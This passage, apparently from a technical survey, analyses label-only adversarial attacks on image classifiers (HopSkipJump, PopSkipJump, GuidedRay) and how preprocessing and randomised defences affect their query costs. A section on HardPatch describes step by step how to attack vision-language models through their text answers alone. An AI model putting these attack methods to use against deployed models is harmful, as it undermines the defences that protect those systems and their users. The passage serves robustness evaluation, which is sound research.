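| Image | HopSkipJump's probe distance | Typical change per value | Probe distance needed to change a typical value by one level |
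|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.0033 | 0.00006 | 0.22 |
| 224×224 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 1.5 |
| 1024×1024 | 0.000003 | 0.000000002 | 7.0 |

If a service rounds every 224×224 image to 256 levels before classifying it, a probe changes only the values that lie almost exactly midway between two levels, about five of the 150,528. Rounding also shifts the whole image by about 0.44 in ℓ2 distance, which typically moves it about 50 times as far across or away from the boundary as the five changed values do. Nearly every probe therefore returns the same label, and HopSkipJump has almost nothing left to average after it subtracts the mean label.

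HopSkipJump also leaves the finished adversarial example so close to the boundary that, if the boundary is flat, saving the example to a file would return it to the original class about half the time.

Computers store numbers with limited precision even when the input is never saved as an image file. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers or coarser ones. Between 0.5 and 1, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. At 224×224, the change in the table is about three of these steps. At 1024×1024, it is about a thirtieth of one step, so the probe would disappear everywhere except in the darkest parts of the image.

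The probes also shrink as the attack gets closer to the original. After 20,000 untargeted queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was 0.84. At that distance, the formula changes a typical value by about a quarter of a step, so many of the changes would be lost. But HopSkipJump had still not converged, which suggests that its probes were providing some useful information. The probes may also have been larger than the formula implies, because Chen and colleagues set the probe distance to distance/*d* in their main text but give a value ten times as large in an appendix that tests this choice.

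Larger probes could help, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that they work as well as smaller ones on small images. For a probe to survive rounding at 224×224, the probe distance would have to be about 15% of the current distance in this example. It is unclear whether real boundaries on ImageNet are flat enough for that, especially in targeted attacks. QEBA avoids part of the problem by rounding its probes in advance.

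An evaluator can detect this failure by checking whether almost all probes in a batch return the same label. Such a batch provides very little information about the boundary's direction, and more queries of the same kind will hardly help.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

Many systems change an image before classifying it. If a service shrinks 1024×1024 images to 224×224, the attacker searches 3,145,728 dimensions, but the classifier receives only 150,528. Shrinking averages out most of a random probe, so to estimate a direction equally accurately, HopSkipJump would need about 21 times as many probes as it would if it searched only the dimensions that affect the shrunken image.

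Cropping usually wastes fewer probes. ImageNet preprocessing often shrinks photographs to 256×256 and keeps the central 224×224 pixels, which discards 23% of the image. Changes to the discarded border have no effect, so an attack that searches the whole 256×256 image needs about 1.3 times as many probes. JPEG compression damages small probes more because it rounds the strengths of wave patterns, often more coarsely than an ordinary file rounds pixel values.

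In their 2022 paper *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that a single processing step in front of a classifier made label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. Attacks that took the step into account worked about as well as attacks on the classifier alone. The original attacks did worse because they used queries on changes that the step removed, not because the step made the classifier more robust.

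These losses depend on the size of the image the attacker sends, which can be much larger than the classifier's input. A study that reports only one of the two sizes can therefore make an attack seem more or less affected by dimension than it is.

### Answers that vary

Defences that add randomness disrupt HopSkipJump's binary search. If they return wrong labels at a fixed rate, the number of queries the search needs rises by the same factor at any image size. Randomness concentrated near the decision boundary can increase that number far more.

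Suppose the chance of getting the wrong class rises steadily from 0 to 1 across a band of width *w* around the boundary. A small probe barely changes this chance, so its label is almost a coin toss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula implies that, compared with a sharp boundary, the number of probes must increase by a factor of about

(0.4 × *w* × √*d*/δ)²

as long as probes stay well inside the band. If δ is distance/*d*, and *w* stays in the same proportion to the distance, this factor grows with the cube of *d*. An attack on a sharp boundary already needs probes in proportion to *d*, so the total grows with the fourth power.

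If the band is only a hundredth as wide as the current distance, HopSkipJump would need about 460,000 times as many probes at 32×32 as it would without randomness. PopSkipJump, which uses a much larger probe distance δ, would need only about 8% more. This explains why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that repeating HopSkipJump's queries took several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. In their tests, HopSkipJump improved greatly with the larger δ, though PopSkipJump still needed fewer queries.

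PopSkipJump also replaces the ordinary binary search with one that keeps a running estimate of the boundary's location and the band's width. It places each query where the expected information gain is highest, and it stops when another query would reduce the number of probes needed for the following direction estimate by less than one.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on networks that drew labels at random according to their scores, switched off random parts of themselves, added noise to the input, or randomly cropped and resized it. In every case, PopSkipJump ended about as close to the original image as HopSkipJump did on the same network without randomness. With strong randomness, an attack could take a million queries, even on these small images. An attack limited to fewer queries would have made the defences look effective when they had only increased the number of queries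 needed.

PopSkipJump's probe distance may not suit large images. It is √*d*/100 times the current distance to the original image. At 224×224 the factor is almost four, so a probe would land much further from the current point than the original image is.

Some randomised defences, such as region-based classification, give less variable answers. This defence labels many random points around an image and returns the majority label, so the answer is stable except near the boundary. Chen and colleagues had to loosen HopSkipJump's search tolerance to 0.01 to attack a digit classifier protected this way. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 on 82% of images, and within an ℓ2 distance of 3 on 93%.

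### Models that answer in text

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HardPatch, an attack that uses only the models' worded answers to questions about images. Ai, Chen and colleagues argue that noise spread over the whole image works poorly in this setting because it often has to be stronger or more extensive to succeed, so HardPatch changes a few small patches instead.

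The attack divides the image into *M* equal patches and blacks out each one in turn, while a separate text model measures how much the answer changes. It ranks the patches by this effect and replaces the most influential one with random noise, then tries *K* small random changes to the noise. It averages the changes that move the answer in the desired direction and adds the result to the patch. After *T* rounds without success, it moves on to the next patch. An attack that uses *p* patches therefore takes at least *M* + *p* × *T* × *K* queries.

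Restricting the search to one patch greatly reduces the number of dimensions. If a 224×224 image has 196 patches, each contains 768 values. HopSkipJump's average of 100 probes would then have a cosine of about 0.28 with the part of the gradient inside the patch, compared with 0.02 when searching the whole image. HardPatch discards unhelpful changes instead of reversing them, so it needs roughly twice as many probes to reach the same cosine, and 100 probes would give only about 0.2.

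Ai and colleagues keep the number of patches fixed and describe this as adapting naturally to different resolutions. The ranking stage does take the same number of queries at any image size, but each patch contains more values on a larger image. At 1024×1024, a patch would have about 16,000 values, and the cosine would fall to 0.04. The later stage therefore needs probes in proportion to *d*, unless the attack also makes its noise coarser.

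Text answers also give an attacker more information than a class label. An answer can get closer to the attacker's target without matching it, so HardPatch, like Square Attack, can compare two images without first finding a decision boundary. Ai and colleagues call HardPatch the first attack on these models that needs only their output, but Zhang and colleagues had already run Square Attack in 2025 by asking such models to compare images.

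Failure is harder to define for these models than for classifiers. A new caption may describe the image correctly in different words, and a model that samples its words at random may change its answer without any attack. HardPatch's patches are also visible, so its successes aren't comparable with those of attacks that must stay within a small ε.

### Telling an unfinished search from a robust model

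A success rate at a single query budget doesn't show whether an attack was still making progress. Yuan and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-10, all with a bound of 0.03, show how much more can be learned from results at several budgets.

| Network | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
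| Adversarial training | HopSkipJump | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| | GuidedRay | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump had failed on more than 90% of images on both networks. With more queries, its success rate rose sixfold on the ordinary network, so the early failures there were due to the limited query budget. On the adversarially trained network, the rate hardly changed. But a flat success rate doesn't prove that a network is robust, because GuidedRay succeeded on almost five times as many images as HopSkipJump on that network within 5,000 queries.

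Success rates also don't show progress made outside the bound. If the bound is 5, an attack that has reduced its distance from 30 to 6 counts as a failure, just like one that has stopped at 30. Recording the distance after each query distinguishes these cases. If the distance is still falling, a larger budget may be enough. If it has stopped falling, the attack may have reached the nearest boundary point, but it may also be stuck at a more distant one or searching a subspace that excludes the best direction.

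If a label-only attack fails on an image but a full-access attack finds an adversarial example within the bound, the network isn't robust on that image, and the label-only attack failed because of its search. The distance to that adversarial example also gives a rough idea of how many queries the label-only attack needs. For example, if the distance is 1 and the bound is 5, the flat-boundary formula gives about 9,900 probes at 224×224. Failure after 1,000 queries would then be unsurprising, but failure after 100,000 would suggest another problem, such as rounding or a poor starting point.

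If the full-access attack also fails, the network may be robust, or its gradients may be masked. Attacks such as Square Attack can check for masking, but scores can be misleading too. *BlackboxBench* includes a defence called AAA that alters the scores to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction. AAA doesn't affect label-only attacks, so each kind of attack can be used to check the other.

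The perturbation bound can affect an attack's success rate as much as the network does. Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks on ImageNet at several ℓ∞ bounds. At 1/255, the best attack succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79%, and every other attack succeeded on all images.

Average query counts, which usually leave out failed attacks, can make large images look easier to attack. GuidedRay averaged 1,169 queries on ImageNet and 1,628 on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded on only 40% of the ImageNet images, despite a much looser bound, and on 81% of the CIFAR-10 images. Studies can also leave out the query counts of attacks that never found a starting point, as Zheng and colleagues did for label-only attacks in their analysis of hard images.

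When a study reports both query counts and success rates, they can help identify how a defence works. In *BlackboxBench*, adding random noise to every input mainly increased the number of queries that attacks needed, while success rates stayed the same or fell slightly. With adversarial training, successful attacks took about as many queries as on an undefended network, but far fewer attacks succeeded. These results suggest that a larger query budget would overcome the random noise, but that adversarial training leaves many images without an adversarial example that these attacks can find within the bound.

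The simplest way to test whether dimension is the problem is to rerun the attack on the same network and images with coarse probes, such as QEBA's. If the attack succeeds within the same query budget, the original search used too many queries on fine detail. If it still fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the coarse patterns may contain too little of the gradient. Shrinking the images is a worse control because it also changes the network's input and how far each image is from the decision boundary.
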